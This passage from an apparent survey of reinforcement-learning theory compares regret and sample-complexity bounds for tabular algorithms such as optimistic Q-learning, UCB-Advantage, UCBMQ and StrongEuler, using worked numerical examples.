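In *UCB Momentum Q-learning*, Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021) say only that it is not clear how to prove a bound for the 1/n learning rate that isn't exponential in H. In the single-path example, the overestimates themselves grow exponentially, so the problem is not only in the proofs.

In general, paths branch and the visit counts differ, so Jin and colleagues follow each error forwards in time. An overestimate at step h + 1 enters one target at step h, and that target has some weight in every later estimate. Its weights over all later visits sum to exactly 1 + 1/H. Summed over episodes, the overestimates at step h are therefore at most 1 + 1/H times those at step h + 1, plus the bonuses and some noise. As in the UCBVI proof, the factor 1 + 1/H compounds to only a constant over H steps. With a learning rate of 1/n, the weights of the i-th target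 would sum to 1/i + 1/(i+1) + …, which grows without limit.

### The bounds, and a gap that is easy to miss

The proof also avoids the $S^2$ term in UCBVI's bound, which comes from the dependence between the model and the value estimates. In Q-learning, the value estimate in each target is fixed before the agent draws the next state, and any overestimate at that state is counted in the sum for the next step.

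The noise in the weighted average is of order $H\sqrt{H/n}$, where the extra $\sqrt H$ comes from using only about $1/H$ of the data. Summing bonuses of this size over all visits, as in the UCBVI proof, gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, or $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$ in terms of the total number of steps $T$.

Jin and colleagues' second version uses a Bernstein bonus based on the variance of the next value. The agent can compute that variance from two running sums per entry, so the memory stays of order SAH. The regret is at most

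$$\sqrt{H^4SAK} + \sqrt{H^9S^3A^3} \;=\; \sqrt{H^3SAT} + \sqrt{H^9S^3A^3},$$

up to logarithms. In the running example with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, the second term is 2.8 million, and this bound is better than the first one only after about nine million episodes. Jin and colleagues didn't know whether the second term is essential or an artefact of their analysis.

For large K, the better of the two bounds is a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound. The gap is easy to miss because Jin and colleagues' upper bound, $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, looks identical to Domingues and colleagues' lower bound, but T counts steps in the former and episodes in the latter. In total steps, the lower bound is $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. Some later papers call the 2018 algorithm near-optimal, which is fair only if one ignores the $\sqrt H$ factor.

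All these bounds are for the worst case. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on problems with clear suboptimality gaps, where regret can grow logarithmically. The next section covers these problems.

### A fixed reference and a small advantage

To remove the last $\sqrt H$, the agent has to use all its data without trusting old values. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, do this by splitting the value of the next state into two parts:

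$$V_{h+1} = V^{\mathrm{ref}}_{h+1} + \big(V_{h+1} - V^{\mathrm{ref}}_{h+1}\big).$$

The first part is a reference, a rough estimate of $V^*$ that the agent learns early and then freezes. Because it no longer changes, old observations of it are as good as new ones, so the agent can average over all n visits. The second part, the advantage, still changes, so the agent has to estimate it from recent visits only. But the advantage is small, so estimating it takes fewer samples.

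Suppose H = 10, the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the agent has made 10,000 visits. Averaging the next value over the last 1,000 visits gives a standard error of about 0.16. With a reference within 1 of the current value, the reference part has a standard error of about 0.05, since it uses every visit. The advantage part, averaged over the last 1,000 visits, has a standard error of at most 0.016 if its values span a range of 1. The standard error of their sum is at most about 0.066, close to what an average over all the data would give.

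Their algorithm, UCB-Advantage, divides the visits to each combination into stages, each longer than the last by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. It updates an entry only at the end of a stage and computes the advantage from that stage alone, so its policy also changes less often. The regret is at most

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^{33/4}S^2A^{3/2}K^{1/4},$$

up to logarithms. For large K this is the optimal rate.

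However, the agent first needs a good reference, which takes many episodes to learn. UCB-Advantage freezes the reference for a state at a given step only after about $SAH^6$ visits to that state at that step. In the example, this is 20 million visits, or 200 million episodes if the agent visits all ten states equally often. The second term of the bound falls below the first only after $H^{27}S^6A^4$ episodes, or $1.6\times10^{34}$ in the example.

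Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the wait by letting the agent check whether the reference is good enough. Their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, keeps a second Q-learning table in which it subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. With high probability, the true optimal value lies between this pessimistic estimate and the optimistic one. Once the two differ by at most 1 at a state, the optimistic value there is within 1 of the truth, and the agent freezes it as the reference. After that, the estimate and the reference never differ by more than 2. States that are easy to learn get a reference early, regardless of the worst-case formula.

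The regret is at most $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^6SA$, up to logarithmic factors. The second term no longer grows with K and is only linear in S, but it grows as $H^6$, and the burn-in in the example is 20 billion episodes. The memory is still of order SAH.

### UCBMQ: correcting old targets with momentum

Ménard and colleagues take a different route. Their algorithm, UCBMQ, goes back to the learning rate 1/n and corrects the old targets explicitly. For each combination of step, state and action it keeps a function U over next states, which tracks the value that the current estimate implicitly assigns to each of them. On the n-th visit,

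$$Q \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)Q + \frac1n\big[r + V(s')\big] + \gamma_n\big[V(s') - U(s')\big], \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{H}{H+n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last term is the momentum. The agent then moves U towards V at the rate (H+1)/(H+n) and adds the exploration bonus to Q separately.

Suppose that at the hundredth visit, with H = 10, the current estimate rests on a value of 8 for the next state, but that value has since fallen to 7. The plain average lowers the estimate by only 0.01, which is too little. The momentum term, with $\gamma_{100}$ = 0.09, lowers it by another 0.09. The total of 0.1 matches what Jin and colleagues' rate would give, but UCBMQ's update is less noisy. Their algorithm puts a weight of 0.1 on the whole value of a randomly drawn next state, whereas UCBMQ puts 0.01 on the whole value and 0.09 on a change in value, which shrinks to zero as the estimates converge.

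UCBMQ has regret at most $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^4SA$, up to logarithms, and was the first algorithm to combine the optimal rate with a second term linear in $S$. The stated constants are enormous because Ménard and colleagues did not try to optimise them. The first term's factor contains $e^{127}$, so the bound is uninformative on the example problem until well past $10^{116}$ episodes.

UCBMQ also loses the memory savings. Storing the functions U requires $HS^2A$ numbers, as many as a model, and Ménard and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is model-based by the memory criterion. It does save time, since each update takes on the order of S + A operations.

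### Burn-in compared

The table gives the burn-in in episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, for A = 2 and H = 10. All the bounds are for step-dependent transitions.

| Algorithm | Memory | Burn-in | S = 10 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | $HS^2A$ | $H^3S^3A$ | 2 million | 2 trillion |
| Modified MVP | $HS^2A$ | $HSA$ | 200 | 20,000 |
| Q-learning, either bonus | $HSA$ | never optimal | – | – |
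| UCB-Advantage | $HSA$ | $H^{27}S^6A^4$ | $1.6\times10^{34}$ | $1.6\times10^{46}$ |
| UCBMQ | $HS^2A$ | $H^5SA$ | 2 million | 200 million |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | $HSA$ | $H^9SA$ | 20 billion | 2 trillion |

Li and colleagues give UCBVI a larger lower-order term, $H^4S^2A$, which would put its burn-in at 200 million episodes for ten states. The table uses the value from Ménard and colleagues, which matches the one in the section on UCBVI.

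The comparison of burn-ins depends largely on the powers of H. UCBMQ has a shorter burn-in than UCBVI only when S is larger than H, and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage only when S is larger than $H^3$. Judging by the guarantees, saving memory requires much more data on small problems with long episodes.

Ménard and colleagues' experiment supports this. They used a grid of 50 cells with four moves, 100 steps per episode and a single reward in the far corner, and gave all the algorithms the same simple bonus so that only the updates differed. Averaged over eight runs, UCBMQ had lower regret than Jin and colleagues' Q-learning, which suggests that throwing away old targets increases regret in practice too. UCBVI did better than both, and a variant of it that plans only one step ahead fell between UCBVI and UCBMQ. As on the combination lock, Q-learning passes a discovery back only one step at a time,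 while UCBVI's planning spreads it through the whole table after one episode.

### Sampling Q-values instead of adding bonuses

PSRL replaced the exploration bonus with a random draw, and the same can be done without a model. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Priyank Agrawal, Shipra Agrawal and Azmat Azati keep a normal distribution for each Q-value, centred on the Q-learning estimate, with variance $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits. At each step the agent draws one value for each action available in its state and takes the action with the largest draw. An action it has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so its draw is often the largest.

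The method has a Bayesian interpretation. If the belief about a Q-value after n − 1 visits is normal with variance $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, and a target is a normal observation with variance $\sigma^2$, then Bayes' rule moves the mean towards the target at the rate 1/n. This rate would be right if the targets were unbiased, but they are biased. The three researchers therefore add a term to the inference problem that rewards a more spread-out posterior, with weight H/n, and treat the target as a more precise observation, with variance $\sigma^2/(H+1)$. The resulting learning rate is (H+1)/(H+n). Jin and colleagues had chosen this rate to make their proof work, whereas here it follows from explicitly allowing for bias that fades as visits accumulate.

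The regret is at most $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, or $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, up to logarithms. This is the same rate as Q-learning with the simple bonus, and a factor of H above the lower bound. Unlike PSRL's guarantee, this bound does not average over a prior, but it requires draws with a large variance. For H = 10, the standard deviation of a draw exceeds 10, the largest possible value, until an action has had about 640 visits. Before that, the agent's choices are close to random among actions it has tried equally often.

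In preliminary experiments, including one on a chain, sampling beat optimistic Q-learning and two other randomised algorithms. Those experiments used a plain version of the method, in which each target contains the largest of the values drawn at the next state. The theorem's guarantee, however, is for a slightly different version with a modified target.

### Q-learning without resets

All these algorithms need episodes of fixed length because they keep a separate table for each step. In a single run without resets, simple extensions of optimistic Q-learning had only reached regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, Agrawal and Agrawal (2025) achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ if there is some state that the agent returns to within H steps on average, whatever it does. The agent needs to know H but not which state this is.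 In a queue, for example, the state could be the empty queue, even though a very long queue may take far longer to reach or may never occur.

Agrawal and Agrawal's algorithm has regret at most $H^5S\sqrt{AT}$ for large T, up to logarithms. Every episodic problem meets the condition for this bound, since each episode ends after H steps. Labelling each state with its step turns the bound into $H^6S\sqrt{AT}$, which exceeds the episodic lower bound by a factor of $H^5\sqrt S$, about 316,000 in the running example. Agrawal and Agrawal acknowledge that their bound is not optimal for episodes. The algorithms with better bounds depend on the fixed episode length and do not carry over to a run without resets.

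## Logarithmic regret when good and bad actions are well separated

The regret bounds so far grow like $\sqrt K$ because, as with bandits, the worst-case problem changes with $K$. On a fixed problem, such as a tree problem whose secret action has an advantage of 0.1 for every $K$, regret can grow as slowly as $\log K$, with a multiplier that depends on the suboptimality gaps $\Delta_h(s,a)$.

The UCB argument is hard to extend to episodes. A bandit agent stops pulling a bad arm once it has estimated that arm's reward well enough. In an episode, an action's value also depends on what follows, so an agent may keep taking a bad action it has tried many times because it still overestimates some state the action leads to. Earlier logarithmic bounds assumed that the agent reaches every state often no matter how it acts, or they held only after a number of steps that could be exponentially large.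 *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) proved a bound without either restriction.

### Clipping small overestimates

Call the overestimation that enters at a single step the surplus, $E_h(s,a)$. It is the agent's estimate $Q_h^k(s,a)$ minus the reward and minus the true average of $V_{h+1}^k$ at the next state, and it is usually about the size of the bonus. For an optimistic agent, the regret of an episode is at most the expected sum of the surpluses along its path. The UCBVI proof adds up all of them. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that the small ones can count as zero:

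$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1) \le 2e\;\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{clip}\big(E_h(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big].$$

Here clip(x) equals x if x is at least $\max\{\Delta_{\min}/2H,\ \Delta_h(s,a)/4H\}$ and zero otherwise, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero gap in the problem.

The argument differs for bad and good actions. An optimistic agent takes a bad action only if it overestimates that action's value by at least the gap. If the surplus at that step is much smaller than $\Delta_h/H$, nearly all of the overestimate comes from later steps. Dropping the surplus then changes the overestimate by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/H, and these factors multiply to at most a constant over the episode.

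A good action has zero gap, so its surplus can't be compared with its own gap. However, a policy that makes a mistake with probability $q$ in an episode loses at least $q\Delta_{\min}$ in expectation. Subtracting $\Delta_{\min}/(2H)$ from every surplus after the first mistake lowers the expected sum by at most half of that loss, so what remains of the surpluses still covers at least half of it.

The logarithm follows from a short sum. After N visits, the surplus is about $\sigma\sqrt{\ell/N}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the next value and $\ell$ a logarithm. It survives the clipping only while $N \le 16H^2\sigma^2\ell/\Delta^2$. Adding the surpluses up to that point gives at most

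$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{4H\sigma\sqrt{\ell}}{\Delta} = \frac{8H\sigma^2\ell}{\Delta},$$

which is of order $H^3\ell/\Delta$ because $\sigma^2$ is at most of order $H^2$. K now appears only inside $\ell$.

### The bound, and when it beats √K

Simchowitz and Jamieson apply this to StrongEuler, a slightly modified EULER, for transitions that are the same at every step. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the smallest gap of the pair over all steps, and let $n_{\rm opt}$ be the number of pairs whose action is optimal at some step, typically about S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

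$$\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{never optimal}}\frac{H^3\ell}{\Delta(s,a)} \;+\; \frac{H^3 n_{\rm opt}\,\ell}{\Delta_{\min}} \;+\; H^4SA\max(S,H)\,\ell\,\log\frac{MH}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

where $M = (SAH)^2$ and $\ell = \log(MT/\delta)$.

The sum over bad actions is nearly unavoidable. For any choice of gaps below H/8, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a problem on which every algorithm with sublinear regret on all problems eventually has regret of at least order $\sum H^2\log T/\Delta$. They leave open whether the correct factor is $H^2$ or $H^3$.

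The same algorithm also satisfies the worst-case bound, of order $\sqrt{HSAT\,\ell\log T}$. The table compares the leading terms of the two bounds, ignoring constants, for S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, with one good and one bad action in each state, every gap equal to 0.1 and δ = 1/T.

| Episodes K | Worst-case bound | Gap-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 million | 8.6 million |
| 10 million | 4.2 million | 9.5 million |
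| 100 million | 14.7 million | 10.4 million |
| 1 billion | 51 million | 11.3 million |
| 10 billion | 176 million | 12.3 million |

The bounds cross at about 51 million episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they cross at $K = H^4SA/\Delta^2$, so with a gap ten times smaller, the crossing comes after 100 times as many episodes. The agent doesn't need to know which side of the crossing it is on. The full theorem applies the $\sqrt K$ rate to bad actions with small gaps and the logarithmic rate to the rest.

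Both bounds are larger than the table shows, because each also includes the burn-in term. In this example, that term is about 1.3 billion at a million episodes, and the complete guarantee drops below HK only after about 160 million episodes.

### Why optimistic agents pay for the smallest gap

Existing optimistic algorithms do incur the term $n_{\rm opt}/\Delta_{\min}$, even though it looks like an artefact because it counts states where the agent acts correctly. Simchowitz and Jamieson show this with a two-step problem, which we illustrate with our own numbers. The agent first chooses left or right and lands at random in one of 50 rooms on that side. Each room has a dud button that pays nothing and a good button that pays a noisy reward, averaging 0.5 on the left and 0.501 on the right. The duds have gaps of about 0.5, and going left has a gap of only 0.001. The reciprocals of all the gaps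 add up to about 1,200.

After the agent has gone left n times, it has seen each left-hand room about n/50 times, so each room's bonus is about $\sqrt{50\ell/n}$. Backward induction averages these bonuses, so it overestimates the value of going left by about the same amount. The agent keeps going left until this overestimate falls below 0.001, which takes about $50\ell/0.001^2$ tries, or 50 million times the logarithm $\ell$. Each try loses 0.001, so the total regret is about $50{,}000\,\ell$.

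An agent needs far less evidence than that, only about a million tries. The errors in the 50 room averages are independent and mostly cancel, so after n tries the average payoff on the left is accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$. But the bonuses are all positive, so they can't cancel. In general, the regret in this family is at least of order $S\log(1/\delta)/\Delta_{\min}$. In 2021, Haike Xu, Tengyu Ma and Simon Du avoided this regret with an algorithm that permanently eliminates actions instead of relying on optimism.

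### Gaps that count the mistakes on the way

The sum over bad actions can also be too pessimistic. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Marinov and colleagues, 2021) gives a deterministic example, to which we have again added our own numbers. In the first state, one action leads to a reward of 0.501 and the other leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between rewards of 0.001 and 0. The gap in the second state is 0.001, so the earlier bound includes a term of 1/0.001 = 1,000 for it. But the agent has no reason to learn which action is better there. It only has to learn to avoid that state, and going there loses 0.5 in reward. Dann and colleagues compare this to a driver who runs a red light at a busy crossing and has no need to learn how best to steer afterwards.

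Their return gap replaces $\Delta(s,a)$ by the larger of two numbers, the gap itself and

$$\frac1H\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{j\le h}\Delta_j(s_j,a_j)\ \Big|\ \pi \text{ reaches } (s,a) \text{ at step } h \text{ after or by a mistake}\Big].$$

The minimum is over policies that can reach the pair in this way. If none can, the return gap is zero and the pair drops out of the bound. For the worthless action in the second state, with H = 2, the return gap is (0.5 + 0.001)/2 ≈ 0.25, and the charge falls from 1,000 to 4. Dann and colleagues prove that StrongEuler's regret is at most of order

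$$\sum_{(s,a)}\frac{\mathrm{Var}^*(s,a)}{\text{return gap}(s,a)}\,\log K,$$

plus terms that don't grow polynomially as the gaps shrink, where $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the variance of the reward plus the next optimal value. The algorithm is the same as before and only the analysis is new. The bound is never worse than the earlier one, and for pairs that an agent can reach only by acting optimally it charges nothing.

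It does not help with the 50 rooms. Going left there lowers the return by only 0.001, so the return gap for the good button is 0.0005 in every left-hand room, and the sum still contains 50 large terms.

### A deterministic problem where optimism wastes episodes

In the rooms problem, random transitions spread the agent's visits over many states. Dann and colleagues prove that optimism can cause unnecessary regret even when every transition is deterministic. On one such problem, an algorithm can achieve regret of order $(\log K)/\Delta$, but every optimistic algorithm with failure probability $\delta$ has expected regret of at least order $S\log(1/\delta)/\Delta$.

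A small road network shows how this can happen. In each episode, the agent takes one road in the morning and one in the evening. At both times there are 50 back roads, which give an average reward of 0.50, and one highway, which gives 0.51. The morning highway leads only to the evening back roads. Every morning back road leads to the same junction, where a left turn goes to the evening highway and a right turn goes to the evening back roads. The best total is therefore 1.01, from one highway and one back road, and 100 routes achieve it. The only mistake is turning right at the junction, which lowers the total by 0.01.

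An agent can test every back road without adding regret by combining it with a highway. Only testing the right turn adds regret, about 0.01 per try. This takes about $1/0.01^2$ = 10,000 tries, times a logarithm, so the regret is about 100 times that logarithm.

An optimistic agent doesn't plan its tests this way. At the junction it treats the 51 evening roads like arms of a bandit and keeps their bonuses roughly level, so early on it takes the highway about as often as any single back road. It chooses its morning road the same way. In the great majority of episodes it drives two back roads, until it has tried each back road on the order of 10,000 times. It makes up to about 500,000 mistakes and has a regret of about 5,000, times the logarithm.

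The agent can test every road without regret because the optimal routes together cover all the roads. If a deterministic problem has a unique optimal policy, Dann and colleagues' upper bound includes only state-action pairs off the optimal path. Up to factors of H, this matches their lower bound, a sum over pairs that no optimal policy visits.

Kunhe Yang, Lin Yang and Simon Du proved in 2021 that Q-learning also has logarithmic regret on fixed problems. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* refines such analyses by using a separate smallest gap for each step. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers linear MDPs, which a later section introduces.

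### Computing the cheapest exploration

The road network suggests working out in advance which tests are cheapest. Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai wrote this down as an optimisation problem in 1997. For a known MDP M, choose a number $\eta(\pi)\ge 0$ for each policy π so as to

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_\pi \eta(\pi)\big(V_M^*-V_M^\pi\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\pi\eta(\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(\pi),M'(\pi)\big)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } M'.$$

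M′ ranges over the MDPs in which the optimal policy of M is no longer optimal, and the divergence measures how much the agent learns from one episode of π about whether it is in M or M′. Playing each π about $\eta(\pi)\log K$ times rules out all the alternatives at the lowest possible regret. If C(M) is the minimum, every algorithm with sublinear regret on all problems has regret of at least about C(M) log K on M. For a bandit with normal rewards, $\eta$ for arm $i$ is proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$ and C(M) is proportional to $\sum 1/\Delta_i$, which gives the familiar logarithmic rate.

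The agent doesn't know M, so it has to learn the allocation η as well. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, show that this can add much more regret than C(M) suggests. In their example, a bandit with A arms also has N arms that give no reward. One of these reveals the best arm with probability of about 0.9, and the others give useless signals. An agent that knows which arm is informative needs only a few pulls of it, so C(M) is a constant, compared with A/Δ without the extra arms. But finding the informative arm takes of order N pulls. The regret from this search vanishes as K grows when divided by log K, so it doesn't appear in the asymptotic theory.

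Earlier instance-optimal algorithms learned the allocation by trying all policies. Since a tabular problem has $A^{HS}$ policies, these algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a number of episodes doubly exponential in $S$. Wagenmaker and Foster's algorithm, AE², estimates the MDP and computes two distributions over policies from the estimate. The first is a near-optimal allocation for the estimated MDP, and the second is designed to distinguish that MDP from those that need a different allocation. The agent plays a mixture of the two. If the allocation also suits the true MDP, the agent explores with close to the least possible regret. Otherwise, the second distribution soon produces evidence against the estimate.

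For any chosen tolerance τ > 0, the resulting regret is at most (1 + τ)C(M) log K plus lower-order terms. These terms depend on the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient, Wagenmaker and Foster's measure of how many episodes the agent needs to tell apart MDPs that require different allocations. For tabular problems the coefficient is polynomial in S, A and H, an exponential improvement. But the leading term dominates only once log K exceeds the coefficient, which would take $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, episodes even if the coefficient were as small as HSA = 200. Wagenmaker and Foster also prove a partial converse: for shorter runs, no algorithm can both come within a factor of 2 of the optimal regret on every problem and reliably identify a near-optimal allocation. Their analysis assumes a unique optimal policy, which the road network doesn't have.

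### Low average regret, heavy tails

In the crude two-arm model of the first section, a lower average regret came with a higher chance of a run with very high regret. For bandits in general, Lin Fan and Peter Glynn showed that algorithms tuned for the lowest possible logarithmic regret exceed a regret of x with probability about 1/x.

Sajad Khodadadian and Mehrdad Moharrami study this trade-off for episodes in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*. They take UCBVI with step-dependent transitions and replace the logarithm in the bonus with a power of K, so that the bonus is about

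$$H\sqrt{\frac{0.35\,S+\mu K^\alpha}{N}},$$

where μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are tuning parameters. For every x above H, they prove

$$\mathbb P\big(\mathrm{Reg}(K)\ge x\big) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\frac{(x-H-m)^2}{c\,H^3K}\Big) + HSAK\,e^{-2\mu K^\alpha},\qquad m = \frac{128\,H^3SA\,(0.35\,S+\mu K^\alpha)}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

with c a constant. (The bound is informative only for x above H + m.) The exponential falls off like the tail of a normal distribution around m. The last term is the probability that the estimated model is ever badly wrong, and no increase in x reduces it. A version of the algorithm that doesn't need K in advance replaces this floor by a tail of about $e^{-(x/H)^\alpha}$.

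In the example with K = 1,000,000 and μ = 1, α = 0.2 gives a floor of about three in a million. With α = 0.5 the floor is below $10^{-800}$, but m is 52 times as large. The structure is the same for optimistic Q-learning, with m of order $H^6SA(\log(HSAK)+\mu K^\alpha)/\Delta_{\min}$ and a constant of about 8,800.

These bounds are loose. With a gap of 0.1 and α = 0.2, m is about 490 million, 49 times the largest possible regret. There is also some doubt about the power of H, because the theorem for UCBVI has $H^3$ in m while the proof sketch in the same paper gives $H^6$. Even with a small m, the exponential has a width of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$, about 32,000 in the example, so the bound doesn't show that regret usually stays logarithmic.

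Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, raise both objections, the $\sqrt K$ width and the $H^6$, and offer sharper bounds. They look for a single function of δ that bounds the regret with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ at once, although the algorithm never receives δ. For bandits, they use the bonus c/N and prove that the regret is at most

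$$\frac{\sigma^2K\log(4/\delta)}{c} + \frac32\,cA + \sum_i\Delta_i,$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the rewards. With $c = \sigma\sqrt{K/A}$, this is of order $\sqrt{AK}\log(1/\delta)$. Averaging it over δ gives expected regret of order $\sqrt{AK}$, the minimax rate without a logarithm. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had conjectured that such an algorithm exists. With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million pulls, the bound is about 5,300 at a confidence of 99% and about 11,800 at 99.9999%.

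In their proof, Lee and Oh add up the noise from all the pulls of bad arms, where errors in opposite directions cancel. This avoids bounding the error in each arm's average separately and taking a union bound over the arms.

For episodes with step-independent transitions, the algorithm EQO+ uses the smaller of two bonuses, $c_1/N$ and $c_2/\sqrt N$. The bonus $c_1/N$ comes from EQO and controls the worst-case regret. The bonus $c_2/\sqrt N$ is UCBVI's Hoeffding bonus when $c_2$ is about $H\sqrt{\log(HSAK)}$. With that choice of $c_2$, EQO+ achieves the minimax rate up to logarithms, and its regret bound grows like log K on a fixed problem. The drawback is a heavy tail, since the regret bound at confidence 1 − δ contains a power of 1/δ.

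Letting $c_2$ grow like $k^{\beta/2}$ with the episode number k, for some β between 0 and 1, makes the tail lighter, but the gap-dependent bound then contains $K^\beta/\Delta$ for each pair instead of log K/Δ, plus a tail term of order $(\log(1/\delta))^{1/\beta}$. For K = 1,000,000 and δ = one in a million, β = 0.2 gives $K^\beta$ = 16, about the same as log K, but a tail term of about 500,000. Increasing β to 0.5 raises $K^\beta$ to 1,000 and lowers the tail term to about 190. David Simchi-Levi, Zeyu Zheng and Feng Zhu had shown that no bandit algorithm can improve the order of this trade-off.

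## Stopping with a good policy: sample complexity and its link to regret

Someone who trains an agent before deploying it needs one good policy, which a regret bound doesn't identify. They care less about the reward lost during training than about how long training takes.

### Three ways to count

Let $x_k$ be the loss in episode k, which is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent plays. Regret is the sum of the $x_k$ over K episodes. Two other measures, both called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), use a permitted shortfall ε and a failure probability δ.

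Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of mistakes, meaning episodes with $x_k > \varepsilon$, in a run that never ends. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, $N_\varepsilon$ is below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

In best-policy identification, the agent stops after some number of episodes and returns a policy, which must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of episodes before it stops is the sample complexity.

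Suppose one agent's policy is 0.01 worse than optimal in each of a million episodes, while another's is 10 worse in each of a thousand scattered episodes and optimal in the rest. Both agents have a regret of 10,000, but at ε = 0.05 the first makes no mistakes and the second makes a thousand. Any of the first agent's policies would be within ε of optimal, while the second agent's last policy could be 10 worse than optimal.

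*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) traces best-policy identification to a 1994 paper by Fiechter, whose agent could restart from the initial state at any time. Later researchers considered this a limitation and instead counted mistakes along a single run. In the episodic setting, the agent restarts automatically after each episode.

### From low regret to one good policy

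Zamir and colleagues take an algorithm with expected regret of at most $\sqrt{C\,H^3SAK}$, for some constant C, and turn it into a method for best-policy identification in four steps.

1. Run the algorithm for $K_0$ episodes and pick one of the $K_0$ policies uniformly at random. The expected loss of this policy is the average regret, at most $\sqrt{CH^3SA/K_0}$.
2. Choose $K_0 = 36\,CH^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, so that the average regret is at most ε/6. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity is at least twice its mean with probability at most 1/2. The chosen policy therefore loses ε/3 or more with probability at most 1/2.
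3. Repeat from scratch $m = \lceil\log_2(2/\delta)\rceil$ times. The probability that all m candidates lose ε/3 or more is at most $2^{-m} \le \delta/2$.
4. Play each candidate for $M = 9H^2\log(4m/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes and return the one with the highest average reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, every average is within ε/3 of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

If nothing goes wrong, some candidate loses at most ε/3, and errors in the averages can lead the agent to choose one that is at most 2ε/3 worse, so the total loss is at most ε. The method takes $m(K_0+M)$ episodes, which is of order $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ unless δ is extremely small.

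Repetition matters because Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee for a single random pick. To reach confidence 1 − δ with one pick, the average regret must fall to εδ, which takes $CH^3SA/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ episodes, as Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) point out in *Beyond No Regret*. The table compares a single pick with repetition for S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and ε = 1, with C = 1 for simplicity.

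| Failure probability δ | One random pick | Repeat and test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 million | 3.6 million |
| 0.01 | 200 million | 5.8 million |
| 0.001 | 20 billion | 8.0 million |

With a high-probability regret bound, the agent could skip the repetition by returning all its past policies as a mixture and drawing one at random before each later episode. The mixture's average loss is then small with probability 1 − δ. But a mixture with an average loss of 0.1 may still have a loss of 10 in one episode out of a hundred, and the standard problem requires a single policy.

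### No algorithm can stop much sooner

Domingues and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with the tree family from their regret proof, in which a secret triple of step, leaf and action raises the chance of a payoff of size m by η. They choose η so that mη = 2ε, so a returned policy is within ε of optimal only if it plays the secret triple in more than half of episodes. A policy can do this for at most one triple.

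Let $p_x$ be the probability that the agent, in the blank world without a secret triple, returns a policy that favours triple x. These probabilities add up to at most 1. In the world where x is the secret, the same probability has to be at least 1 − δ. For an agent to behave so differently in the two worlds, its data must carry evidence of at least $(1-p_x)\log(1/\delta) - \log 2$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each play of x contributes at most $4\eta^2 = 16\varepsilon^2/m^2$. The agent therefore has to play x on average at least

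$$\frac{m^2}{16\varepsilon^2}\Big[(1-p_x)\log\frac1\delta - \log 2\Big]$$

times in the blank world. Summing over all triples, whose number is of order HSA, and using that m is of order H, they obtain an expected sample complexity of at least

$$\frac{1}{3456}\cdot\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

for H ≥ 4, ε ≤ H/24 and δ ≤ 1/16, under the same conditions on the tree as before. If transitions are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

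Every policy is optimal in the blank world, so the agent can't give a wrong answer there. It still has to explore for this long, because it can't distinguish the blank world from one with a secret until it has tested every triple.

The constants differ greatly. For the ten-state example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the sum over the 24 triples gives about 5,500 episodes, while the conversion with C = 1 gives 579 million.

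The lower bound on the number of mistakes has the same order. On the tree family, a deterministic policy is within ε of optimal only if it plays the secret triple. An agent that makes at most F mistakes plays that triple in most of its first 2F + 1 episodes, so a majority vote over those episodes identifies it. F must therefore be at least about half the sample complexity. Domingues and colleagues' bound for PAC-MDP algorithms has the constant 1/6912, half the constant in their sample-complexity bound.

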